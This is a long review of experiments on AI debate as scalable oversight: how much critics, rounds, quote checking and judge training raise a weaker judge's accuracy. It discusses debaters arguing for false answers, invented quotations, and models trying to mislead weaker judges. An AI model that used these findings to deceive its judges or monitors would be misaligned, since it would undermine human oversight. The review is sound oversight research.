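| Programs | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 (−3.4 to 3.1) |

For the last two pairings, Elasky and colleagues estimate that they would probably have detected a gain of more than three to five points, so a smaller gain is still possible.

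In the first three pairings, judges also scored higher with debate than with the proposed answer alone, which rarely happened in Kenton and colleagues' experiments on tasks where the judge sees the whole problem. Qwen3.5-35B's macro-F1 was 0.66 when it saw only the problem and the program, 0.69 with consultancy and 0.83 with debate. For the three judges that gained, the critic's opening message by itself added 14 to 18.5 points to the judge's score with the answer alone.

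The share of wrong answers that these three judges endorsed was 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points lower with debate than with consultancy, while the share of right answers they rejected hardly changed. Endorsing fewer wrong answers is the more useful improvement for training, because endorsing a wrong answer rewards the model for faulty work, whereas rejecting a right one only withholds a reward.

When Claude Opus 4.5 saw only the answer, it instead rejected many correct solutions to puzzles it could seldom solve itself. The critic's opening message raised its approval rate by 33 percentage points for correct answers, but also by 8.5 points for wrong ones.

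### What makes a critic useful

Elasky and colleagues explain the split between the pairings with a condition they call a usable advantage, which has one part about the critic and one about the judge.

The critic must be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. A stronger model may not meet this condition, even though models are usually better at checking answers than at producing them. The debaters solved 60% to 74% of the problems alone and scored 76% to 91% as checkers. They were better at checking than at solving in all five pairings, including the two in which debate failed, so this gap can't explain why debate failed in some pairings and not in others.

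In the three pairings that gained, the critic had a clearly higher macro-F1 than the judge scored when it saw only the proposed answer. In the gpt-oss pairing the critic scored slightly lower than the judge, and in the smaller Qwen pairing it scored only 0.7 points higher, so those judges had little to gain by adopting the critic's opinion.

The judge must also check the critic's claims. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, describe a programming problem in which this worked. The task was to build a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given number s. The proposer's program treated s as impossible only if it was smaller than n. But the smallest possible sum is 2n − 1, which occurs when every other node hangs directly from the root, so that the root's subtree has n nodes and each of the other n − 1 subtrees has one.

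Without a critic, the judge traced the sample inputs and one trivial case, and accepted the program. The critic pointed out the true minimum and gave a case where the program fails. The judge then worked out the minimum itself, tried n = 3 and s = 3, where the sum has to be at least 5, and rejected the program. It could do this by checking one small example, without knowing how to solve the problem.

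In another problem, judged by gpt-oss-20B, the proposer's program was correct for every n ≥ 1 but wrong for n = 0, and the critic pointed this out. The judge wrote a table of checks that showed the program handling zero as a special case, which the program did not do, and then rejected the critic's objection with high confidence.

Elasky and colleagues reviewed transcripts in which the judge had reached the right verdict and counted how often it had done its own checking.

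| Debaters and judge | Judge checks: answer alone | Judge checks: consultancy | Judge checks: debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | 94% | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash | 78% | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.5 | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and 20B | 67% | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | 61% | 67% | 53% |

Each figure comes from 51 to 89 transcripts and has a margin of error of 10 to 13 points. The judge gpt-oss-20B checked less often when it had a critic, as if the critic had already done the checking. Its rate fell from 82% to 31%, which is much too large a drop to be chance. The fall for the smallest Qwen judge, from 67% to 53%, is less certain, although it checked only 25% of the time when it read just the critic's opening.

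Where debate helped, the judge's macro-F1 was within three points of the critic's. A judge who simply copied the critic would show the same match, so the evidence that these judges did more than copy comes from the transcript reviews. The match also means that the critic's performance limited the judge's in these pairings. Most of the critic's errors were wrong answers it failed to notice, and it seldom invented objections to right ones, so a judge who followed it was mostly safe.

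The experiment can't show which part of the condition matters more, since both failed in the same two pairings.

A critic that is no better than the judge on average can still be right where the judge is wrong, as the critic was about n = 0. The judge would have benefited from checking that objection. So training a judge to check claims might help even when no critic better than the judge is available, but the five pairings don't test this.

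### How firm the gains are

Debate may help only because it uses more computing, with two models working on each problem instead of one. To test this, Elasky and colleagues ran a version of consultancy on the programming problems in which two consultants each separately wrote and defended a solution. Macro-F1 rose by 2.1 points with the Qwen3.5-35B judge, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.24), and fell by 5.6 points with the Qwen3-4B judge (p = 0.003). On these problems, adding a second advocate did not provide the benefit of a critic. They didn't repeat the test on the puzzles.

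The judge's instructions mattered more. The original prompt told the judge to work through an example, treat the proposer's defence as biased, name a concrete failing input before ruling a program wrong, and lean towards "correct" when in doubt. Elasky and colleagues deleted all four instructions and had Qwen3.5-35B judge the same transcripts again.

| What the judge reads | Macro-F1, original prompt | Macro-F1, simpler prompt |
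|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 0.661 | 0.746 |
| Consultancy | 0.692 | 0.774 |
| Debate | 0.833 | 0.847 |

Deleting a few instructions from the judge's prompt reduced the gain from debate from 14.0 points to 7.3, almost entirely because the judge's accuracy with consultancy rose by about 8 points. Elasky and colleagues treat 7.3 as the more reliable estimate for this pairing, and it is still highly significant (p < 0.001). But the edit improved consultancy slightly more than adding the critic then did. The same edit made gpt-oss-20B worse under every protocol, by 2 to 7 points, partly because it began to return verdicts in a broken format. It still gained nothing from debate. Nobody reran the puzzle pairings with the simpler prompt, so their gains of 14 and 15.7 points may also be too high.

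Elasky and colleagues warn that five pairings are too few for a general rule. They also derived their condition from the same five results it explains. The most capable pairings were the ones that gained, and the puzzles are much harder than the programs, so general ability could explain some of the pattern. In every pairing, the judge came from the same developer as the debaters and may share some of their blind spots.

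The answer key can be unreliable too. In earlier debates on BigCodeBench, a set of Python tasks, judges endorsed 90% of the programs that failed the tests, compared with 30% when they saw only the program. Many of the tests were faulty. One task asked for a series of dates including both the first and the last day. For 1 to 10 January that gives ten dates, but the test expected nine, so it marked both debaters and the judge wrong for agreeing on ten. An automated review flagged problems in 646 of the 1,140 tasks.

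The main reason for caution about the newer study's gains is that its critic argued for a falsehood only when it was mistaken, whereas in the debates of Kenton and colleagues one model always had to defend a false answer. This may be a large part of why the newer study found gains over the lone judge and the older one mostly didn't, although the models, tasks and measure also differed. The gains show that an honest second opinion can help a weaker judge on a problem the judge can see in full. They provide less evidence of how well a judge would do against a model that tries to mislead it, the danger Irving and colleagues designed debate to address.

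### Research code and unfamiliar facts

A research note from November 2026 compared debate with a lone judge for reviewing research code and found little or no benefit.

Carro and colleagues tested debates in which the debaters knew far more about the subject than the judge. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, each with one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological developments that few people know well, such as mirror life. For one pair, the judge had to decide whether American policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s had restricted an existing market or only supported exploratory research. Each debater wrote up to 100 words in each of three rounds.

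Debate helped the human judges. Among people who questioned a single consultant, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a difference within chance. Of five commercial AI models that judged without any instructions about what to believe, only GPT-5.2 improved significantly, from 84.8% to 90.4%. Three small open models all became less accurate after reading the debates.

Starting accuracy probably explains some of the difference between people and models. The human judges began below chance, while the commercial models were already right on 85% to 93% of the questions before the debate and had little room to improve. The small models had more room, but they may not have been able to tell which side's account was true. A debate about facts gives them little to check, because neither side can point to a line in a program or a cell in a grid.

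## Which parts of a protocol raise accuracy

A debate has an opponent, a set number of rounds, a speaking order, a word limit and, in hidden-text tasks, usually software that checks quotations. When debate beats consultancy, the comparison doesn't show which of these features was responsible. Finding out requires changing one feature while keeping the judge, the debaters and the questions the same.

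Adding a second model to argue against the first has raised accuracy by a clear margin, and letting debaters quote the source text has also helped. Changing what debaters do after their opening statements has mostly made no measurable difference.

### The number of rounds

In a three-round debate, each side can state its case, attack the other's and then defend its own. Khan and colleagues chose three rounds because they thought three was the fewest that allowed a real exchange. To test the effect of length, they had GPT-4-Turbo argue for up to six rounds on 400 QuALITY questions, in both debate and consultancy.

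A GPT-4-Turbo judge stayed accurate in longer debates but did no better than after one or two rounds. A GPT-3.5-Turbo judge became significantly less accurate after the second round. But in consultancy, accuracy rose with the number of rounds. Khan and colleagues suspect that the judge becomes more skeptical of a consultant as it asks more questions. A debate judge may not need the extra questions, since the opponent already gives it reasons to doubt.

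Kenton and colleagues cut their debates and consultancies from three rounds to one and found no significant effect on accuracy in either. Their debaters write at the same time, so a one-round debate consists of two opening statements with no replies. The test could still have missed a small gain. The five visible-text tasks have 640 questions in total, and at accuracies around 70%, the difference between two independent sets of 640 verdicts has a margin of error of about 5 percentage points.

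These tests used only model judges. Of the 16 human judges who answered a survey by Khan and colleagues, none usually decided after the first round, and 44% said that more than three rounds would be useful. People may therefore use later rounds in a way that models don't, but wanting more rounds is weak evidence that they would make judges more accurate.

### Replies to the other side

Elasky and colleagues tested the effect of replies more directly. In a short version of their proposer-and-critic debates, the judge reads the proposed answer and the critic's opening but not the two rounds of speeches that follow. The table compares macro-F1 for the short and full debates on the programming problems. The Qwen judges read debates by Qwen3.5-122B, and the gpt-oss judge read debates by gpt-oss-120B.

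| Judge | Judge's prompt | Critic's opening only | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | Original | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Simpler | 0.847 | 0.847 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Original | 0.847 | 0.837 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Simpler | 0.846 | 0.839 |
| gpt-oss-20B | Original | 0.769 | 0.787 |
| gpt-oss-20B | Simpler | 0.707 | 0.732 |

The speeches never raised a Qwen judge's score. The gpt-oss judge scored about 2 points higher with them, but debate didn't help that judge significantly with or without the speeches. In the three pairings where debate beat consultancy, the judge gave the same verdict with and without the speeches on 94% to 99% of problems.

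The extra text sometimes did harm. Elasky and colleagues looked at problems where the Qwen3.5-35B judge accepted a program after reading the opening but rejected it after the full debate, even though both debaters thought it was right. The judge tended to make up counterexamples, often with arithmetic mistakes, and trust them over the debaters.

The speeches made the two weakest judges, gpt-oss-20B and Qwen3-4B, check more, but debate did not make either judge more accurate. Among its correct verdicts, gpt-oss-20B did its own checking 16% of the time after the opening alone and about twice as often after a full debate.

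Replies have helped in two other experiments. Letting debaters trained by self-play answer each other raised accuracy by 3.7 points on the harder hidden-text questions. In Kenton, Janzer and colleagues' work on training, a rebuttal round helped a deliberately weakened judge. Replies may therefore matter more when the debaters are trained or the judge is weak.

Human judges in the debates run by Khan and colleagues reached the wrong verdict 12% of the time. In 26% of the debates they got wrong, the debater with the right answer had not responded adequately to its opponent, so perfect replies could have corrected roughly 3 verdicts in every hundred. By the same estimate, better quotes could have corrected about 8.

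### Simultaneous or sequential turns

When debaters take turns, the second can answer the first's final argument, but the first can't reply. Having them write at the same time removes this advantage, but each then replies to what the other wrote a round earlier. Kenton and colleagues compared the two formats and found no significant difference in accuracy, which makes sense if replies add little to accuracy in general.

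A debate can also work without any exchange between the debaters. In *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, Ansh Radhakrishnan reports that earlier attempts at Anthropic had failed because the models didn't engage with their opponents and lost coherence over several rounds. He therefore had two copies of a model based on Claude 2 each write a single opening statement that rebutted the objections it expected, without seeing the other's statement. On 500 QuALITY questions, a judge who read both statements was right 73.1% of the time before any training as a judge, compared with 67.2% for a judge who saw only the question and the two options. If the two sets of verdicts were independent, the margin of error on that 5.9-point gain would be nearly 6 points, so the gain is suggestive at best.

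### Questions from the judge or the opponent

Khan and colleagues were surprised that their human judges did no better when they could ask questions, since questions should let a judge steer the debate towards whatever they are unsure about. When GPT-4-Turbo asked the questions instead, on 400 QuALITY questions, model judges became less accurate.

Elasky and colleagues tested judge questions in a pilot with Qwen3.5-122B on visible problems, found no significant effect and left them out of their main experiments. Kenton and colleagues also left them out, because of Khan and colleagues' result. The evidence from human judges therefore comes mainly from one test on 47 questions about stories, where a judge may not know enough about the story to ask for the right passage. Debaters ignoring the judge's questions doesn't seem to be the problem, since it contributed to only 5% of human judges' errors.

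Khan and colleagues did not cleanly test whether questioning the consultant raises accuracy, because even the consultancies that their human judges only read included questions from GPT-4-Turbo.

Khan, Kenton, Elasky and their colleagues didn't include cross-examination, in which a debater questions an earlier copy of its opponent, in their protocols. Kenton and colleagues list it as future work, and Barnes and Christiano gave no accuracy figures for it, so we don't know from this work how much it raises accuracy. TruthfulQA would be a good place to test it, because half of the wrong verdicts that Kenton and colleagues studied there involved a debater exploiting an ambiguous question.

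### Quotes, and software that checks them

The *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* used software to check debaters' quotations from the hidden text. The check was strict enough to mark innocent copying mistakes as unverified, and it did not limit how much a debater could quote. Radhakrishnan would have added a limit if debaters had started copying out whole stories, but the amount they quoted stayed about the same throughout training.

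Khan and colleagues tested the effect of quotes by running debates and consultancies with arguments only, with quotes only and with both. Under both protocols, accuracy was lowest with arguments alone and highest with quotes alone. They argue that a debater or consultant with the wrong answer can lie more easily without quotes, and that free-form argument helps the wrong side more than the right one. They kept the arguments in their main experiments because people find them easier to read and because real AI systems explain themselves in ordinary language.

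This test removes the quotes and the check together, so it can't show how a judge would do with unchecked quotes. Kenton and colleagues read the result as a sign that quote verification accounts for most of the judge's accuracy, but the test supports that only for the quotes and the check combined.

In a second experiment, Khan and colleagues took finished transcripts and relabelled one debater's verified quotes as unverified. With their original instructions, this hardly changed the judge's accuracy, so the judge believed unverified quotes about as much as verified ones. When they rewrote the instructions to stress the verification marks, accuracy was high if the wrong side's quotes had been relabelled and low if the right side's had. The marks can change a model's verdict, but only if its instructions draw its attention to them.

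An experiment could isolate the gain from quote checking by removing the marks that show which quotes software has verified and changing nothing else. Khan and colleagues, Kenton and colleagues, and Radhakrishnan don't report such a test. The gain probably depends on the debaters. GPT-4-Turbo's quotes were mostly genuine, which left the software little to catch, while weaker models made up more of theirs. But GPT-4-Turbo had also been told that software would check its quotes. A debater trying to deceive the judge might invent passages freely if told that nobody would check.

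The check also needs a source text. Kenton and colleagues doubt that people overseeing much more capable systems will have a tool like this. Khan and colleagues suggest that other fields will need other kinds of evidence, such as simulators in mathematics or experimental data in physics.

### Choosing the best of several arguments

In best-of-N selection, a debater writes N versions of an argument and the best one is used. This improves the debaters without changing the debate's rules, but researchers usually set it along with the rules. It raised judge accuracy in Khan and colleagues' debates, though GPT-4-Turbo's arguments stopped getting more persuasive beyond 16 versions.

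When Kenton and colleagues used a single version of each argument instead of the best of four, accuracy didn't fall substantially, although the selected arguments seemed more persuasive. They call this a mildly negative sign for debate as a training method, because best-of-N is a low-compute substitute for training a model to win.

The two studies also differ in which model picks the winning argument, not only in the number of versions it picks from. In Kenton and colleagues' setup, the debater model compared its own four arguments. In most of Khan and colleagues' experiments with model judges, GPT-4-Turbo was both selector and judge, so the debaters submitted what that judge was likely to find convincing. When Khan and colleagues used GPT-4-Base as the selector instead, the GPT-4-Turbo judge became less accurate. Part of the gain may therefore come from fitting arguments to a particular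 judge.

Khan and colleagues also tried having a critic that had read the story comment privately on a debater's draft, which the debater rewrote before the judge saw anything. Debaters were more persuasive with this feedback than with no help, but less persuasive than with best-of-N using the same number of model calls.

### Word limits and answer order

Word limits and answer order mostly affect whether an experiment measures accuracy fairly. In a tournament over 291 questions, Khan and colleagues asked Claude 2.1 and GPT-4-Turbo for arguments of 100, 200 or 300 words, and the longer ones won more often. Before they set limits, they couldn't tell whether an improved debater was arguing better or just writing more. They then asked for 100 words and rejected any argument outside 70 to 150 words.

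The tournament shows that longer arguments win debates, but not how length affects accuracy when both sides write the same amount. Khan and colleagues tested short and long arguments with human judges, but report accuracy only for all the human trials combined.

Debate's lead over consultancy doesn't seem to come only from giving judges more to read. Khan and colleagues gave consultants double the word limit, and debate still led to higher accuracy. Kenton and colleagues gave debaters and consultants the same 150 words per turn, so debate judges could read about twice as much argument as consultancy judges. That may have inflated debate's lead, though probably not by much, since cutting either protocol from three rounds to one had no significant effect.

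Model judges also tend to favour the answer in a particular position, either first or second. Suppose a judge is right 80% of the time when the right answer comes first and 60% when it comes second. Its average accuracy over the two orders is 70%, but it will score 80% in an experiment that always puts the right answer first. When Khan and colleagues swapped the answers, GPT-4-Turbo sometimes changed its verdict and was more than 98% sure both times, so they had every debate judged in both orders.

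Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference in average accuracy between using both orders and choosing one at random. The judges were still biased, more so in debate than under other protocols, but the bias cancelled out on average. Choosing the order at random is therefore enough and takes half as much compute.

Accuracy can also go up because debaters with the wrong answer concede. When Khan and colleagues reworded a small part of their consultant's prompt, concessions affected another 3% of all questions. When they gave the wrong side its own tips on how to deceive, accuracy went up, usually because the debater admitted that its answer was wrong. They recommend choosing prompts by how often the debater wins across both the right and wrong sides, because concessions lower that score.

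### One critique and no debate

The simplest way to give the judge a second view is to show one critique alongside the answer. William Saunders and colleagues (2022) tried this with summaries, and Nat McAleese and colleagues (2024) with model-written code. According to Elasky and colleagues, the critiques in both studies helped people find flaws, but the critics sometimes invented problems. Saunders and colleagues also found that larger models write better critiques, but their own work is harder to criticise. So if the critic and the author improve together, the judge won't necessarily find more of the mistakes.

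Elasky and colleagues measured what one critique adds when the judge is a weaker model. The table compares a judge that sees the answer and the critic's opening with one that sees only the answer.

| Debaters and judge | Gain in macro-F1 | Change in approval of right answers | Change in approval of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | +18.5 points | +1.8 points | −35.0 points |
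| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash | +17.7 points | +12.3 points | −20.5 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.5 | +14.0 points | +33.3 points | +8.5 points |
| gpt-oss-120B and 20B | −1.6 points | +0.9 points | +4.5 points |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | +2.3 points | +3.4 points | −0.6 points |

The gains in the first three rows are significant, but the changes in the last two are not. With the simpler judge prompt, the first gain falls to 10.1 points, which is still far larger than any change in macro-F1 from the later speeches. Elasky and colleagues therefore suggest a cheaper procedure for labelling answers, in which one model answers, an independent critic checks the answer once, and the judge reads both. They suggest it only for labelling because later speeches might still be useful for training.

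A single critique can also give false reassurance. In a pilot on competition mathematics, Elasky and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-122B a problem about sharing candy among 25 students. The proposer added up the numbers from 0 to 24 and answered 300. The critic confirmed the arithmetic and called the reasoning sound without checking whether this was the right sum to calculate, and the official answer was different.

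### Why an opposing voice does more than extra turns

Adding a second participant isn't enough to raise accuracy unless it opposes the first. In Elasky and colleagues' test, a second consultant that defended its own solution didn't provide the benefit of a critic. But in the self-play experiment, two consultants arguing for opposite answers gave nearly all the benefit of a full debate on the easier questions.

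A likely reason is that an opponent looks for what a lone advocate leaves out, and can usually put the best of what it finds into its opening. Later rounds help only if the opponent then finds a decisive point it missed in its opening. Because it is still the same model, it will often miss the point again.

The formula ½ + ½pr shows how quickly these gains shrink. Suppose the judge recognises the decisive point 90% of the time (r = 0.9) and a lone consultant brings it out 20% of the time (p = 0.2), so the judge is right 59% of the time. If an opponent's opening raises p to 0.8, accuracy rises to 86%. If another round then brings out the decisive point in a tenth of the remaining cases, p becomes 0.82 and accuracy rises by less than one percentage point. These numbers are invented, but the experiments show a similar pattern.

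The extra rounds added little even though there was room for improvement. In Khan and colleagues' experiments, the model judge was still about 16 points less accurate with debate than when it read the whole story. In the programming debates, the critic was the limit, since a judge who benefited from debate already scored about as well as the critic and learned little from more of its speeches.

All of this applies to questions that one passage or one failing input can settle. In the prime-counting example, by contrast, the judge depends entirely on the rounds to narrow the claim. None of the experiments on rounds and replies made debaters narrow a claim this way. The judge read everything the debaters wrote, and most of the debaters had no training in debate. The results are therefore good evidence that extra turns add little to short, free-form debates between today's models, but they hardly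 test the structured debates that the theory describes.

### The tests side by side

In the table, evidence counts as strong only when the effect is well beyond chance and does not depend on a single small set of questions.

| Part | Test | Size of effect | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent, text hidden | Khan and colleagues: consultancy against debate | +22 points for a model judge, +10 for people | Strong for models, moderate for people |
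| Critic's opening, problem visible | Elasky and colleagues: answer with and without it | +14 to +18.5 points of macro-F1 in three pairings, no significant change in two | Moderate, and sensitive to the judge's prompt |
| Second consultant, not opposed | Elasky and colleagues, two pairings | +2.1 points (not significant) and −5.6 points of macro-F1 | Weak, a preliminary test |
| More rounds | Khan and colleagues: up to six; Kenton and colleagues: three against one | No gain in debate, a loss for a weak judge | Moderate, model judges only |
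| Speeches after the critique | Elasky and colleagues | −1.3 to +2.5 points of macro-F1 | Moderate, programming problems |
| Turn order | Kenton and colleagues | No significant difference | Weak, one test |
| Judge questions | Khan and colleagues; pilot by Elasky and colleagues | None for people, a loss for model judges | Moderate |
| Quotes and checking together | Khan and colleagues: arguments with and without quotes | Higher accuracy with quotes, shown only in a chart | Moderate |
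| Checking alone | None of these studies | Unmeasured | None |
| Best-of-N | Khan and colleagues; Kenton and colleagues | A gain in the first study, no substantial change in the second | Mixed |
| Longer arguments | Khan and colleagues | More wins, unclear effect on accuracy | Weak |
| Both answer orders | Kenton and colleagues | No significant difference from random order | Moderate |
| Cross-examination | None of these studies | Unmeasured | None |

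## What changes when a different AI model judges

When the protocol and the debaters stay the same, any change in accuracy comes from the judge. In the 2023 and 2024 experiments, more capable models judged debates more accurately, but a better model made little difference in consultancy. In one 2026 experiment, a judge more than three times as large as another scored no better. Training a judge on debates with known answers raised accuracy by a few points, while changing the judge's instructions had mixed effects.

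### Three judges for the same debates

Khan and colleagues ran a debating tournament with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, then had Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo judge the same transcripts. The debaters argued both sides in each of the 40 matches, so a judge that couldn't tell good arguments from bad ones would give each debater about half of the wins. The table shows how often each judge sided with the stronger debater in the three most lopsided matches.

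| Stronger debater | Weaker debater | GPT-3.5-Turbo judges | Claude 2.1 judges | GPT-4-Turbo judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo, best of 32 | GPT-3.5-Turbo, best of 8 | 69.6% | 74.7% | 81.9% |
| GPT-4-Turbo, best of 4 with critiques | GPT-3.5-Turbo, best of 2 | 71.0% | 75.7% | 82.9% |
| Claude 2.1, with critiques | GPT-3.5-Turbo, single version | 70.5% | 78.7% | 86.5% |

Across all 40 matches, win rates differed from 50% by an average of 5.1 percentage points with GPT-3.5-Turbo as judge, 7.5 with Claude 2.1 and 9.4 with GPT-4-Turbo. All three judges ranked the same three debaters at the top and the same four at the bottom, so the weaker judges seem to have had similar preferences but applied them less consistently.

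Judges that distinguished more clearly between debaters were also more accurate. GPT-4-Turbo was the most accurate of the three at every level of debating skill. Khan and colleagues advise against using a weaker judge, because GPT-3.5-Turbo and Claude often gave confusing results and were more easily misled by trivial features of one side's argument.

Part of GPT-4-Turbo's lead may come from its second role, picking the debaters' best arguments. Only one of the 40 matches had no selection or critiques on either side. In that match, GPT-4-Turbo beat Claude 2.1 in 60.7% of debates when Claude 2.1 judged, 58.2% when GPT-4-Turbo judged and 57.8% when GPT-3.5-Turbo judged. The choice of judge made little difference there, but a single match between two fairly good debaters is a weak test.

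The protocol also limits how much a better judge can help. Khan and colleagues had all three models judge the same transcripts on 400 questions. Stronger judges were clearly more accurate in debate but hardly more accurate in consultancy. This is probably because even a stronger judge can't weigh a passage the consultant left out.

### Four judges on nine tasks

Kenton and colleagues compared more judges on more kinds of questions. Gemma 7B was the weakest judge, GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro were roughly level, and Gemini 1.5 Pro was the best, which matches the order of the models' general ability. On the hidden-text tasks, the stronger models tended to be more accurate under every protocol, including when they read the article themselves.

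That last detail makes the gain from a stronger judge harder to interpret. A stronger model may do better after a debate because it weighs arguments better, or because it would have answered more questions correctly even without the debate. These explanations are hardest to tell apart on visible tasks, where Gemini 1.5 Pro was the best judge of debates but was more accurate without them.

A judge may also favour arguments written by models like itself. Kenton and colleagues found that the Gemini judges rated GPT-3.5's arguments lower than its general ability would suggest, and they suspect the judges preferred the style of their own model family. Gemini 1.0 Pro also rated Gemma 7B's arguments higher than Gemini 1.5 Pro did. Khan and colleagues saw no clear sign of this bias. In one of their matches, GPT-4-Turbo's arguments beat Claude 2.1's in 57.3% of debates when Claude 2.1 judged, but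 in only 51.5% when GPT-4-Turbo judged.

### Judging skill and general ability

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* puts judges and debaters on one scale. In early 2025 its researchers had 13 models, from Llama 3.2 3B to ChatGPT-4o, act as judges and as debaters in three-round debates. They gave each model one rating as a judge and another as a debater. If J is the judge's rating and D is the rating of the model arguing both sides, the expected accuracy is

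1 / (1 + 10^((D − J)/400))

A judge with the same rating as the debaters is right 50% of the time, and a judge rated 400 points above them is right 91% of the time. D measures how often judges go wrong when a given model argues, so accuracy falls as D rises.

The researchers then compared these ratings with each model's general ability, measured by its Chatbot Arena score, which comes from users' votes between pairs of answers. The 13 models scored from 1,103 to 1,377. The researchers fitted one line to the judge ratings and another to the debater ratings. They allowed either line to go flat at the ends, because a model may be too weak to do a task at all, or so good at it that more ability makes no difference.

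On TruthfulQA, QuALITY and PrOntoQA, accuracy rose with stronger judges but barely changed with stronger debaters. On BoolQ, it changed little with either. Kenton and colleagues had warned that models probably already know many of BoolQ's facts, which would leave a better judge with less to gain from a debate.

The slope determines how much a better judge raises accuracy. If a judge's rating rose by half a point for each point of general ability (an invented figure), replacing the weakest of the 13 models with the strongest as judge would add 137 points to J. That is enough to raise a judge's accuracy from 60% to 77%. If the debater slope were zero, replacing the weakest debaters with the strongest would not change accuracy.

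The researchers call the flat debater line promising because it suggests that a specialised judge could cope with very persuasive models. But it is less encouraging for the hope in "AI safety via debate" that better debaters would help a fixed judge. If they did, D would have fallen as the debaters improved. Khan and colleagues had found that better debaters helped the judge, and Kenton and colleagues found a smaller effect.

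The evidence is thin. Each dataset supplied only 20 questions, so the accuracy of one judge with one debater has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points. Pooling results across debaters reduces this error, but every judge's rating still depends on the same 20 questions. Chatbot Arena scores partly measure which answers people like rather than a model's ability. The researchers prompted the debaters to argue for their side but did not train them to win.

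The paper also estimates how often debate would succeed when the overseen model is 400 points above the first trusted judge and intermediate models oversee one another in a chain. The estimate is 51.7%, compared with 9.4% to 13.5% for the paper's three other oversight games. Debate's lead means little because, as the researchers point out, a judge who guesses is right half the time. The 13 models also span only 274 points, so the estimate assumes the fitted lines continue well beyond the data.

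### Training the judge

The *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* also describes an attempt to train the judge that read two opening statements so that it named the right answer more often. Radhakrishnan trained this judge and a "blind" judge, which never saw the arguments, on the same 1,586 questions and answers, then tested both on 500 other questions.

| Training step | Judge who reads the arguments | Blind judge | Difference |
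|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.1% | 67.2% | 5.9 points |
| 25 | 74.7% | 66.0% | 8.7 points |
| 50 | 77.7% | 67.0% | 10.7 points |

Training raised the judge's accuracy by 4.6 points, which removed 17% of its errors. The debaters were also being trained, but each figure in the table pools the same set of debaters, so the improvement came from the judge. The judge had probably become better at reading arguments, because if it had learned some pattern in the questions that gave the answer away, the blind judge could have learned it too, and the blind judge didn't improve.

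The judge was also less easily swayed when one debater was much stronger than the other. The gain is still modest for a test of this size. If the verdicts before and after training came from two independent sets of 500 questions, the margin of error would be about 5 points. Using the same questions and several debaters should narrow that margin.

Khan and colleagues' fine-tuning of GPT-3.5-Turbo on debates between people also helped. After training on a few hundred examples that gave only the letter of the right answer, the model was about as accurate as Claude 2.1 without fine-tuning, the next-best model in their comparison. Training a version to imitate the human judges' written reasoning made it less accurate. They suggest that weighing a debate is hard for these models and that copying people's reasoning prevented this one from learning to do it.

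Both experiments taught the judge how to weigh two sides. But Arnesen, Rein and Michael, who ran the self-play experiment with double consultancy, trained theirs to be calibrated because an untrained judge believed the consultant about 90% of the time. When a calibrated judge says it is 70% sure, for example, it is right 70% of the time.

A judge that sides with 90% of consultants can be right at most 60% of the time, because half of the consultants defend the wrong answer and the judge must accept at least 80% of those. Judges in the self-play experiment reached 73.5% accuracy with single consultancy on the easier questions, which is possible only if they sided with the consultant in at most about 77% of cases. This is consistent with training having made the judge more sceptical, but it doesn't show how much of the accuracy came from training.

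Calibration also makes consultancy a fairer baseline, because less of debate's lead then comes from the judge's gullibility.

All this training needs questions with known answers, which people lack when they oversee a model that knows more than they do. Radhakrishnan therefore proposed a stricter test, in which researchers would train the judge on several tasks with reliable answers, then freeze it and move to a new task where only the debaters keep learning. If the frozen judge gave reliable verdicts there, its skill would have carried over. The results on QuALITY can't show this, because the judge practised on the same kind of question it was later tested on.

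### Votes, examples and instructions

Some changes to a judge cost almost nothing. The table lists those that researchers tested with debate.

| Change | Tested by | Effect on accuracy in debate |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of three verdicts from the same judge | Khan and colleagues | +4 points for GPT-4-Turbo |
| Two to four worked examples in the prompt | Khan and colleagues | +6 points for GPT-4-Turbo, a loss for GPT-3.5-Turbo |
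| Six worked examples | Kenton and colleagues | No significant gain |
| Reasoning in writing before the verdict | Kenton and colleagues | No significant change, or a loss |

Voting raised accuracy by 4 points and removed 19% of the errors, which implies that the judge was right about 79% of the time before voting and about 83% after. If its verdicts had been independent, a majority of three would have been right 89% of the time. More votes didn't help, so the judge was evidently making the same mistakes each time it read a transcript. In consultancy, voting lowered accuracy by up to half a point. If a judge is inclined to believe the consultant, asking it again mostly produces the same verdict.

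Each worked example was a past debate with its correct answer. Khan and colleagues took theirs from debates between people about QuALITY stories, so their judge's examples closely resembled the test questions. Kenton and colleagues tested nine quite different tasks, which may be why they found no significant gain. Using debates that human judges had got wrong worked no better than picking debates at random, and adding more than four examples either made no difference or lowered accuracy.

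Kenton and colleagues were surprised by the result for written reasoning (chain-of-thought), because it usually helps models with mathematics and logic. They suspect that a weak judge that works through the problem itself then ignores the debaters' reasoning, which may be better. That suggests a judge should check the debaters' claims rather than try to solve the whole problem. The programming debates run by Elasky and colleagues also support this, because the judges that gained from a critic were those that regularly checked its objections.

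The simpler prompt that Elasky and colleagues tried helped Qwen3.5-35B but made gpt-oss-20B worse, so a prompt tuned for one judge may not help another.

Another option that takes little extra work is to keep only the verdicts that a judge is confident about. This works poorly with an overconfident judge, which can be just as sure when it is wrong. Khan and colleagues found that GPT-4-Turbo was overconfident under both protocols, especially in consultancy, where even its most confident verdicts were not very accurate.

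### Newer judges and reasoning models

Since late 2024, developers have trained models to reason at length before they answer, which is a deeper change than asking an older model to write out its steps. Such a model might make a better judge because it can test a claim before accepting it. A clean test would have the same model judge the same debates with extended reasoning on and off, but such tests are hard to find.

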